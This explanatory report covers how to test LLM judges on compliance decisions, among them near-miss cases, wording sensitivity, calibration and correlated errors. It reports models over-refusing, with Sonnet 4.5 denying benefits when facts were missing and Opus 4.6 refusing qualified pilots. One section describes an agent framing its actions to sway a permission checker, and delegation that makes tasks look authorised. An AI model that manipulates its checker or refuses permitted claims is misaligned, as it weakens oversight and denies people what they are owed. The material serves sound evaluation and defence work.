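*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, from November 2026, includes a case study in which models reviewed decisions on rooftop-solar applications in India. Some decisions relied on a clause that a later clause had replaced. When any objection counted as a catch, Qwen 2.5 14B caught 62% of these decisions and Gemma 4 26B caught 76%. When an objection counted only if the model said the clause was no longer in force, the rates fell to 33% and 24%. The models also objected to 40% and 45% of the correct decisions, so many of their catches were probably due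 to chance.

These figures are only illustrative, because the case study failed its own quality checks. A person who applied the scoring rule by hand agreed with the automatic scorer on 35 of 50 replies (70%), far below the planned 95%. When reviewers checked a sample of the supposedly correct answers, they judged only 57% to be correct. The researchers base none of their findings on the case study.

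Their main study uses a sounder answer key, the official index of internet technical standards, which lists the documents that have replaced others. Requiring the right reason made almost no difference to newer models' catch rates. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 outdated citations under either way of scoring, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43. The reason mattered much more on correct answers. Gemini objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current document, but never because the document was out of date, so counting every objection would have made it look far worse at this check than it was.

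Another control is to change the date the question asks about. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly objected to 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of the same 48 when the question concerned a date on which the old document was still in force. It was reacting to old documents in general, not comparing dates.

The study also found that models can base a verdict on a summary instead of the documents. The researchers gave the models both documents, plus a status line that sometimes wrongly listed the old one as "in force". Of 24 such cases, Gemini caught the problem in 23 without the line but only one with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections, but also brought back false alarms. An office whose files include a field such as "leave status: none" should therefore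 test models on some files where the field contradicts the documents.

### A test for the expense policy

The office can build its own test from one compliant claim. This example uses Marta's original claim, filed on day 42 during a period that medical leave excuses. Each row of the table changes one thing about that claim unless marked otherwise.

| Part of the test | Change | Right answer | Right reason |
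|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant claim | none | pay | all conditions met |
| Near-miss case | Marta is a contractor | do not pay | not an employee |
| Near-miss case | no receipt | do not pay | receipt |
| Near-miss case | ticket costs 200 euros | do not pay | sum |
| Near-miss case | approval dated 5 March | do not pay | late approval |
| Near-miss case | Marta was on holiday, not medical leave | do not pay | late filing |
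| Missing fact | no leave record | ask | leave unknown |
| Missing fact | approval has no date | ask | approval date unknown |
| Altered rule | limit lowered to 100 euros | do not pay | sum |
| Altered rule | limit raised to 300 euros | pay | all conditions met |
| Altered rule | approval allowed up to a week after purchase, and approval dated 5 March | pay | all conditions met |
| Deleted rule | no policy supplied | ask | no rule to apply |

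If the policy also says that medical leave does not excuse people who filed other claims during that leave, that clause needs a near-miss case too. Each condition needs at least one such case, and about 30 to catch a model that skips the condition only occasionally, as calculated earlier.

Passing near-miss cases does not establish that a model is using the policy. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) trained a small model on pairs of cases that differed in exactly one condition. The trained model judged both cases correctly in 98.7% of new pairs, compared with 30% for the untrained version. It might have done so by learning what such decisions usually look like. The paper does not claim that the model follows rules, because it had not yet tested the model with deleted or altered rules.

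Most of the altered rules should change the correct answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, swaps the legal provision while keeping the facts fixed. It treats cases where the correct answer changes as cleaner evidence, because two provisions can properly lead to the same verdict. A few alterations, like the 300-euro limit, should leave the answer unchanged, to catch a model that reacts to any edit. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) similarly records whether each altered fact in a criminal case should change the legal result.

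The office can also copy the crossed design. One policy could allow 200 euros for train tickets and 100 for hotels, and another could reverse the limits. Testing a 140-euro ticket and a 140-euro hotel bill under each policy gives four cases, and the model passes only if it gets all four right.

The simplest way to check the model's reasons is to have it name each unmet or unknown condition from a fixed list, so that a program can compare its answer with the last column. A person or another model has to grade written explanations. *AdaGuard* (2026) includes a scoring guide that covers whether the verdict follows from the analysis, whether the explanation identifies the deciding fact, and whether it applies only the policy supplied. Two people should grade some of the same explanations before the office trusts the scores, because the solar study's scorer did so badly.

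The office needs to score the verdict and the reason separately, because either can be right without the other. In the clinical study, the author read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run. Nine noted that the reported value contradicted the patient's record, but the judge still called the run safe. If the expense model names the late approval and still pays the claim, it has found the unmet condition but not applied it. If it refuses the late approval under both the original policy and the one that allows a week, it is probably following its own assumptions about expense policies.

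## Testing whether wording changes the verdict

Rewording a rule should not change the verdict, though altering what the rule requires often should. A model shows framing sensitivity when its verdict changes after the rule or the facts are reworded without changing their meaning. Whether Marta gets her 140 euros from the expense office would then depend on who wrote the prompt or how well Marta writes.

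The wording can vary in at least five ways:

| What varies | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this claim meet the policy? | Does this claim break the policy? |
| Order | Conditions first, medical-leave exception last | Exception first |
| Answer format | Yes or no | A (pay) or B (do not pay) |
| Irrelevant detail | The policy alone | The policy with its version number and review date |
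| Account of the facts | Dates, sums and documents | The same facts in a letter from Marta about a hard month |

The two questions in the first row are opposites only if the file has enough information to decide every condition. If the leave record is missing, a careful reader could answer no to both. A test with reversed questions should therefore use cases with enough information to decide every condition, or allow "not sure" as an answer.

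### The form of the question

Some US judges have asked language models what an ordinary speaker would understand by a word in a contract. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such answers are. It used 138 insurance disputes modelled on real policies. In one, a policy covers car accessories, and the model must decide whether a navigation device damaged in an accident counts as an "accessory". The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways, using 15 models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

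A model gave the same judgment under all nine questions in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the most consistent model, did so for only five of the 138 disputes. The table shows how often each question produced a judgment different from the model's most common one for that dispute.

| Question | Judgments that differed |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
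| Is he not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A, not covered; B, covered | 24% |
| Choose: A, covered; B, not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

Models probably often answered the last question as if it asked whether they agreed. People find such questions hard too, and a sensible office wouldn't use them, so the figure of 9 in 2,070 overstates the problem for a well-written prompt. But even without the four worst questions, models were unanimous only a third of the time.

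The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per dispute. GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question was the closest match, explaining 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered (R² = 0.60). With the best-fitting cut-off, it would have matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

This study tests the meaning of single terms, so its rates don't apply to a condition such as "filed within 30 days". But the problem also affects conditions that depend on an ordinary word, such as whether a screenshot is a "receipt". By the product formula, a rewording that changed 2% of the answers on each of eight met conditions would change the verdict on 15% of compliant cases.

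The models in the study are old and answered without reasoning first. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned first, although its answers still differed from people's.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) covers the three-part definition of hearsay. It has about 60 yes-or-no questions, many of them leading or negated, for each of 94 hearsay cases, and similar sets of questions for other tasks in law, finance and medicine. Nine open models answered 52% to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and none got every question right for any case. Even a model with 99% accuracy and independent errors would get every question right for only about 55% of cases.

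Their multiple-choice results, which don't include hearsay, are easier to apply. Models were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70% to 90% when it suggested the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one. For all nine models, suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy more than attaching one-sided facts to a neutral question. An office should therefore remove leading questions from its prompt first. These models also had to answer without reasoning first.

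Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but it still affects their verdicts. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series, whether people in 14 moral dilemmas "should" or "should not" do something. Agreement between models fell from 73% to 59% when the question used "should not". A reasoning version of Grok was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the version without reasoning.

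Part of the instability came from the answer format, which forced the models to agree or disagree. People who read a sample of the full responses found that this format overstated real endorsement by 38%. Compliance verdicts may be more stable than verdicts on moral dilemmas, which have no written rule to apply. But the format problem still applies to undecidable cases, where forcing a yes or no can make uncertainty look like inconsistency.

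### Reordered policies and irrelevant detail

Weng and colleagues, whose strict and lenient policies appeared in the previous section, ran the closest test of compliance verdicts. They also rewrote the safety policy without changing its meaning, by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the meaning. They also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that rate.

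| Model | Changes when the same prompt is repeated | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Extra changes, all three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

In three of the four small models, moving the exceptions changed 6% to 9% of verdicts on top of the changes expected by chance. Some of these extra changes were in cases that were not borderline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model, showed no effect beyond chance, which is encouraging for offices that can afford such a model.

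Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as meaningless rewrites did, so the figures in Weng and colleagues' paper don't support their description of the models as reacting to both with comparable strength. But an extra 6% of verdicts changing after a meaningless rewrite is still far too much for an office that wants 99% of its verdicts to be right.

Adding version numbers and committee notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. Most of these changes were from "safe" to "unsafe", perhaps because the notes made the policy seem stricter. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but it changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when nothing was added, so the notes probably explain only part of its 10.5%.

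The models rarely failed on the same cases, and their ranking by sensitivity to rewording depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the small models to rewrites of one policy and the most sensitive to rewrites of another. An office therefore has to test its own model with its own policy.

### Sympathetic and slanted accounts

Hardship stories have little effect when the rule is explicit. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on nine decisions about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. In one, an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680. One version adds a moving account of the applicant's housing troubles, another adds an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden, and a third raises the score to 700, which should change the verdict.

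The verdict differed between the emotional and neutral versions in 2.9% of 6,734 pairs. Slightly more than half of these changes went against the applicant, so the emotional stories did not help applicants overall. Most of the changes were probably due to chance, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. The results were similar when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore such stories.

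The third version changes the evidence to test whether a model with stable verdicts also responds to the facts. Models responded correctly at least 97% of the time in most of the loan and triage scenarios, but only about half the time in two of the grade appeals, so their stability on those appeals is less reassuring. A direct order swayed verdicts far more than a sad story did. Seven of the eight models complied when the prompt included an instruction to approve regardless.

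Slanted accounts matter more when the decision is open to judgment. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, had three small models decide which side should win in US Supreme Court cases. They retold each case to emphasise values that favoured the side the model had not chosen. This changed 40% to 49% of the decisions, compared with 19% to 25% for an ordinary paraphrase. Describing the options more vividly changed about as many decisions as a paraphrase, or fewer.

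Some of these retellings may not preserve the facts. One retelling in the paper turns a post with "harmful ideology" into a contested idea that opens a debate, and a moderator could reasonably treat those as different posts. The models are also older and smaller than most of those Chun and Elkins tested. Even so, the contrast between the two studies makes sense, because a letter about a hard month is unlikely to change how a model applies a 30-day limit but could affect whether it judges a hotel bill "reasonable".

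Naming the author of a text can also affect how models judge it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed when given no source, but the agreement broke down when the researchers attributed the statements to another model or to a person of a stated nationality. An office can leave out details about the author when no condition depends on them.

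### An agent's account of its own actions

An AI agent also has a stake in getting its actions approved. It might tell the permission checker that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion or that a file certainly belongs to the user. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its checker's input so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a wrong decision.

When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the checker did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic explains that a shorter record is easier to read and less likely to expose the checker to the agent's framing. It gives no figures for this comparison. It also reports the two additions together, so the agent's framing may not be the main cause.

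Hiding this material from the checker conceals who owns a job and whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Supplying selected facts separately, as described earlier, would reduce this problem without showing the checker the agent's explanations.

The checker needs to see the user's own words because they are evidence of consent. When Anthropic showed it only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

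Delegation can also reintroduce the agent's framing. When one agent delegates work to a second, the second agent's checker receives the first agent's instructions as if a user had written them, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instructions at delegation, while the original request is still available for comparison.

### How to measure framing sensitivity

To measure framing sensitivity, an office needs cases with known verdicts and two wordings that a person has checked for equal meaning. *DeFrame* (2026) includes a simple pair in which both wordings give the same facts about a water-damage claim, but one asks whether to approve it and the other asks whether to reject it. The office should change one thing at a time and run each wording at least twice to find out how often verdicts change by chance.

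Suppose it tests 100 compliant and 100 near-miss claims. Wording A asks whether the claim meets the policy, and wording B asks whether it breaks the policy. After converting the answers to "pay" or "do not pay", the office gets these invented results:

| Comparison | Claims with different verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two runs with wording A | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Two runs with wording B | 10 of 200 (5%) |
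| One run with A and one with B | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The 12% is the flip rate. The repeat-run baseline is the average of 3% and 5%, so

excess flip rate = 12% − 4% = 8%

If the model pays a claim with probability a under wording A and b under wording B, and the runs are independent, the expected excess for that claim after this subtraction is (a − b)². It is zero when the wording makes no difference, however erratic the model is. The comparison should be between single runs, because a majority verdict over several runs is steadier, and comparing it with one reworded run while subtracting the same baseline would understate the effect. That may be why some of the excess rates Weng and colleagues report are negative.

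Because the difference is squared, a small shift in the same direction across many claims barely raises the excess. If the chance of payment rises from 50% to 60%, the excess is only 1%. The office should therefore also count how many verdicts change in each direction. Suppose 20 of the 24 claims go from "pay" under A to "do not pay" under B, and four go the other way. If the wording had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 600 tests.

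The known verdicts show which wording is better:

| Change from A to B | Compliant claims | Near-miss claims |
|---|---|---|
| From "pay" to "do not pay" | 15 | 5 |
| From "do not pay" to "pay" | 2 | 2 |

Wording B adds 13 false fails and removes three false passes. In the earlier batch of 900 compliant and 100 near-miss claims, it would add about 117 false fails, costing 2,340 euros, and remove three false passes, saving 420 euros, so the office should keep wording A.

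It should also decide in advance how to count answers that its software cannot read. In the study by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave malformed answers to 153 of 735 reworded prompts. Counting these as changed verdicts would raise the model's excess rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

### What the remedies fix

A fixed template is the easiest remedy. It stops staff from rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". Kruse (2026) argues for a locked prompt to help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. He had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about the word "vehicle", and the simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones. This result is more hopeful than that of Purushothama and colleagues, but it concerns one well-known survey. A template applies any bias in its wording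 to every case, so the office has to test wordings before choosing one. A template also has no effect on the wording of the letters and posts that the model judges.

Neutral summaries of the facts address that second problem, but the evidence for them is indirect. Slanted retellings changed verdicts in open-ended cases, and Anthropic's checker did better without the agent's account, but none of these studies tested whether summarising a slanted file restores the right verdict. A summary can also omit a decisive fact, such as the date of Marta's approval, or repeat the original's slant. Fixed fields, like those in the expense program, are safer for dates and sums but don't help with a condition like "reasonable".

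Asking both ways reveals unstable verdicts, which the office can then send to a person. In the example above, that would be 24 of the 200 claims. Asking both ways also doubles the number of requests, and it misses any claim that the model gets wrong under both wordings. Weng and colleagues suggest combining verdicts across equivalent policies but leave it to future research to test whether this reduces instability without losing accuracy.

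Telling the model to be objective has the worst record. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, it raised the average flip rate from 22–32% to 51–53%. Random answers to a two-way choice would flip half the time, so the instruction seems to have made the decisions almost arbitrary. Asking these small models to reason step by step also made them less stable, although models trained to reason did better in other studies. Prompts that sound sensible can make judgments worse, as happened when extra instructions led Opus 4.6 to accept unqualified pilots.

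Hwang and colleagues reduced the flip rates to between 13% and 21% by combining a prompt about core values with changes to the models' internal calculations. An office that uses a closed model through a supplier can't change those calculations, but it can choose a model with low framing sensitivity and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

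## When to trust the model's confidence

If the expense office can't make every verdict reliable, it can still try to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong and have a person check those claims. Many systems do this with a confidence score, a number that should equal the chance that the verdict is right.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To measure this, the office takes claims with known verdicts, groups them by the model's confidence and works out the accuracy of each group. Here are invented figures for 1,000 claims:

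| Confidence | Claims | Right verdicts | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 591 | 98.5% | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 250 | 215 | 86% | 4 points |
| 70% | 150 | 90 | 60% | 10 points |

This model is overconfident in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of claims, is its calibration error:

0.60 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.8 points

The model's confidence scores need to have a low calibration error, and they also need to be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. The model is right on 89.6% of the claims, so if it gave a confidence of 89.6% every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't show the office which claims to check.

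An average can also hide large errors on one type of case. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized open models on content moderation and found all of them overconfident, with calibration errors of 13 to 37 points. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, was off by 3 points on harmful content but by 73 on harmless content, most of which it flagged as harmful. The office should therefore make separate tables for compliant and near-miss claims.

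Temperature scaling, a common correction, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor fitted on labelled cases. In Hu's tests, it cut calibration errors to between a third and a sixth of their original size. But it doesn't change the verdicts or their ranking, so it doesn't help find the wrong ones. It can also make the probabilities worse when there are few labelled cases. When *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted it on 32 to 64 judgments per task, the probabilities improved on one task and worsened on two.

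### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any model, but the scores are coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91% of the scores from chat models without a reasoning mode were multiples of 5%, which makes it hard to tell a 96% case from a 99% case.

A system can also read the probabilities that the model computes for each possible answer, such as "yes" and "no", though some suppliers hide them. These probabilities are not necessarily better than stated confidence, which was better calibrated for every model in Hu's main comparison.

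Decision models such as Jev return probabilities directly, along with a separate field called "confidence". The two differ. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, give the formula for a choice between n options, where p is the probability of the likeliest one:

confidence = (n × p − 1) / (n − 1)

With two options, a probability of 90% corresponds to a confidence of 80%. An office that requires a confidence of 90% therefore requires a probability of 95%.

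The third method is to run the same case several times and count how often the verdicts agree. Agreement shows only that a verdict is stable, so a model that repeats the same error looks certain. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused seven spacecraft pilots in all 70 repeat runs, and this method would have given those refusals a confidence of 100%. The other two methods have a similar weakness. If a model never checks whether the approval came beforehand, uncertainty about the approval date probably won't lower any of its scores.

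Wording can also change the score when the verdict stays the same. When Imperatrice and colleagues described outcomes as losses instead of gains, Jev's probability for the riskier option rose by 34 points on average in one scenario, though its choice changed in only 3% of responses. If a system defers cases that score below a fixed threshold, a shift like that can change who decides them. Tests of framing sensitivity should record the scores as well as the verdicts.

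### Confidence in the whole test

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for Marta's claim: employee 99%, receipt 98%, sum 99%, prior approval 70%, and filed in time or on medical leave 95%. The claim is payable only if all five conditions hold, so the model's confidence that it is payable should be at most 70%, the probability of the least likely condition. It should be at least 61%, because the five conditions' chances of failing add up to 39%. If the conditions were independent, it would be 64%.

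The ceiling applies only to confidence that the test is met. Confidence that it is not met must be at least 30% here, because that is the chance that the approval was late. A condition that offers alternatives, such as "filed in time or on leave", must be at least as likely to be met as the likelier alternative.

The office can check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing any right answers. For each claim, it asks for the probability of each condition in separate requests, and for the probability of the whole test in another. It then counts the claims where the whole test gets a higher probability than the least likely condition. It should make every request twice to see how much the probabilities vary by chance.

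In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran a similar check on questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, when they should have added up to 1. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when the researchers read the probabilities of its first word.

Imperatrice and colleagues tested whether Jev follows the rule that two conditions together can't be more likely than either one alone. They asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version of this problem but wrong in all 500 responses to an adapted version, with a confidence of about 95%. Across 30 more scenarios, it was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses,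 with error rates for individual scenarios ranging from 0% to 100%.

Some general-purpose models do much better. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke the rule in English, and the worst of five models broke it 10% of the time. In these tests, models estimate how likely events are, which is different from judging a file, so the office should run the check on its own claims.

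The check can catch a model that reports low confidence in one condition when asked about it alone but high confidence in the whole claim. Passing does not show that a verdict is right, because a model that overlooks the late approval and gives every condition 99% still passes.

### Overconfidence on legal questions

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer AI systems 60 cases on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or more in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%.

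Accuracy was lowest, at 50% to 70%, on the ten cases about a 2018 change in the law and related developments. The researchers suspect that the systems relied on the many older judgments in their training data. They also acknowledge that the prompt may have raised the systems' confidence by telling each one to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

Calibration can be better on plain checklists. Rao and Callison-Burch measured Jev's calibration error at 6 to 10 points on two sets of yes-or-no criteria, one for chemistry answers and one for chatbot replies about health. That is accurate enough to put cases in a rough order for review, but not for an office to take "99%" literally, because if the true figure is 93%, seven judgments in 100 will be wrong instead of one.

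### When a fact is missing

A model can be well calibrated on complete files and still decide cases that it should leave open. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested this with 250 questions on unemployment benefits in Colorado, using the state's guidance for its staff. They withheld at least one fact needed for the decision in 56% of the questions.

| System | Right on complete cases | Deferred when facts were missing |
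|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, requirements checklist | 89% | 89% |

On average, the four systems deferred in only 15% of the incomplete cases. Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact. The basic prompt was part of the problem because it called for a "clear determination" and didn't include "inconclusive" as a possible answer. The detailed instructions included it, but they also made GPT-5.2 defer in many complete cases.

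The checklist method did well on both kinds of case. The first step lists the legal requirements, the second marks each as satisfied or unaddressed, and the third reviews the marks and decides whether any gap matters. Combining the three steps into one lowered the deferral rate from 89% to 75%, so the separate review seems worth keeping. The researchers wrote both the method and the test cases. In real files, evidence is more often conflicting or vague than clearly missing.

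Models are most likely to miss a gap when only one fact is missing. GPT-5.2 with the basic prompt deferred in 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, far above its average. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced all the evidence for 300 claims with evidence about other claims. A small model still decided 43 of them and a larger one 21, so both usually left the claims undecided. The office's own test removes one fact at a time because a model that defers when the whole file is irrelevant may still decide a case when one leave record is missing. The largest models in RuleSafe-VL also usually treated undecidable posts as decidable.

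The same tendency appears with legal citations. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models which of several legal holdings a court had cited a case for. In 1,670 items, he replaced the right holding with a wrong one and offered "none of these" as an answer. Six inexpensive language models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. Jev picked one in 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right holding was present.

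The expense program defers only if an unknown fact could change the verdict. The same rule works for tests that add up points. In *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a case is decidable if the lowest and highest possible totals fall on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold for stroke risk is two points, an 80-year-old with heart failure reaches it regardless of any missing facts. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a system that applies this rule to clinical risk scores.

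The office should keep "unknown" separate from low confidence, because a second reader can't find a leave record that isn't in the file.

### Second opinions from other models

A cascade can reduce the cost of handling doubtful cases by having an inexpensive model decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger model. This improves accuracy only if the first model passes on cases it would have gotten wrong and the stronger model gets them right.

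Rao and Callison-Burch tested both assumptions in September 2026 on the 5,003 judgments mentioned earlier, which come from nine panels, or sets of human-graded texts. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels with graded scales and checked how three language models had judged the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's error in 242 of 252 judgments (96%). If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 50%, even after allowing for shared habits such as grading more harshly than people. For a second decision model, the language models repeated 87% of such errors, against an expected 48%.

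Cascades therefore gained little accuracy. The best was 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model, even with a threshold chosen after seeing the answers. Most saved money, often more than half the cost of the best language model.

The study used essays, dialogue and answers to questions, and nobody has repeated it on compliance files. Human raters also disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of those errors may be matters of opinion. Whether an approval was late is less open to opinion, and models might share fewer errors on conditions like that.

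Voting has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model-based judges choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two judges always err together. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

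By the formula, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated, at 0.56, among three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

The formula does not predict how often a vote is wrong, but the correlation does set limits. Suppose three models each wrongly pay 10% of near-miss claims. The chance that two particular models both wrongly pay the same claim is

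0.1² + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

The majority's error rate then depends on how often the third model joins them.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Near-miss claims the majority wrongly pays |
|---|---|---|
| None (fully independent) | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.9% to 8.7% |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 6.0% to 14.0% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the majority vote removes at most four of every ten false passes and could add some. The measured results fit this. In one set of 400 comparisons, the three leading models were right 92% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On a set about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, three points below the models' average.

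A second model is more useful for flagging answers that need review. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model chose the same one, and sent disagreements to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Both models agreed on the remaining wrong citations, so no threshold on agreement will find them.

### Choosing a threshold

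The office can now decide which verdicts to accept without review. The method described by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, starts from labelled cases. For each possible threshold, the office counts the errors among the cases it would keep and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then chooses the threshold that keeps the most cases while this upper limit stays below its target. With the 1,000 invented claims from the start of the section:

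| Accept if confidence is at least | Claims kept | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 850 | 44 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 104 | 10.4% | 12.1% |

If the office will accept errors in 3% of the kept claims, it has to set the threshold at 99% and defer the other 400. As in the earlier test for false passes, confirming a 1% target takes about 300 claims with no errors, or about 475 with one error. The office should report the share deferred next to the error rate, because a system can reach almost any target by deferring nearly everything.

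The overall error rate among kept cases can still be low when the model falsely passes a large share of the near-miss cases. Suppose only 40 of the 600 kept claims are near misses, and all nine errors are among them. The overall error rate would be 1.5%, but the office would wrongly pay 22.5% of the near-miss claims it kept. It needs separate limits for the two types of error here as well.

When the best of many thresholds is chosen on a set of cases, its results on those cases look slightly better than they should, so the final figures should come from cases that weren't used to choose it. Demir set his thresholds on 30% of the items and reported results on the other 70%. The threshold needs to be set again for each new version of the model.

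In content moderation, sending posts to human moderators when the model's confidence falls below a threshold may select the wrong posts. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that a model's confidence can be higher on posts that people disagree about, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. A platform that wants people to judge contested posts should check whether the signal it uses to select posts for review tracks disagreement between its moderators.

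### The default for doubtful cases

Every system also needs a rule for cases where the model's confidence falls below the threshold. The system can request more facts, pass the case to a person, or apply a default verdict. A default verdict is easy to overlook because it may be hidden in the software's settings.

Agent Gym, a Google Cloud system for checking and correcting AI agents, treats ambiguity as compliant by default. In *Agent Gym*, Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on invoices. A model compares an agent's decision with the company's rules, using confidence thresholds of 90% for violations and 70% for ambiguous cases. The system reports a violation only if all three runs find it, and it labels a case "fully compliant" if the compliance score is 80% or more.

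The researchers call this conservative. It does reduce false alarms, but it also misses more real violations. If the runs were independent and each wrongly reported a violation in 10% of compliant cases, requiring all three to agree would cut that to 0.1%. But if each run caught 90% of real violations, all three would agree on only 73% of them. The 80% cut-off could also miss violations. If the score is the share of conditions met, Marta's late-approved claim meets four of five and counts as fully compliant.

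This default makes sense for a tool that would lose its users if it constantly raised false alarms. A permission checker usually needs the opposite default. Claude Code's checker, for example, blocks a deletion when it can't determine which folder the command would delete. The model's accuracy doesn't determine either choice. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool should make this decision, rather than the tool's vendor. The same applies to an expense office or a benefits agency.

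Costs can inform the choice between paying, refusing and deferring a claim, but they don't settle it. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being payable. The office puts the cost of a false pass at 140 euros and a false fail at 20, so the expected cost of an error is 56 euros if it pays the claim and 12 if it refuses. If a review costs 5 euros, the office should defer the claim. If a review costs 15, refusing is cheapest for the company, but six out of ten claimants refused on this basis would be entitled to their money.

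## What human review must do

Deferring a claim to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer judges it better than the model would. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this depends on what reviewers see and how many decisions they have already made.

### Approving an agent's commands

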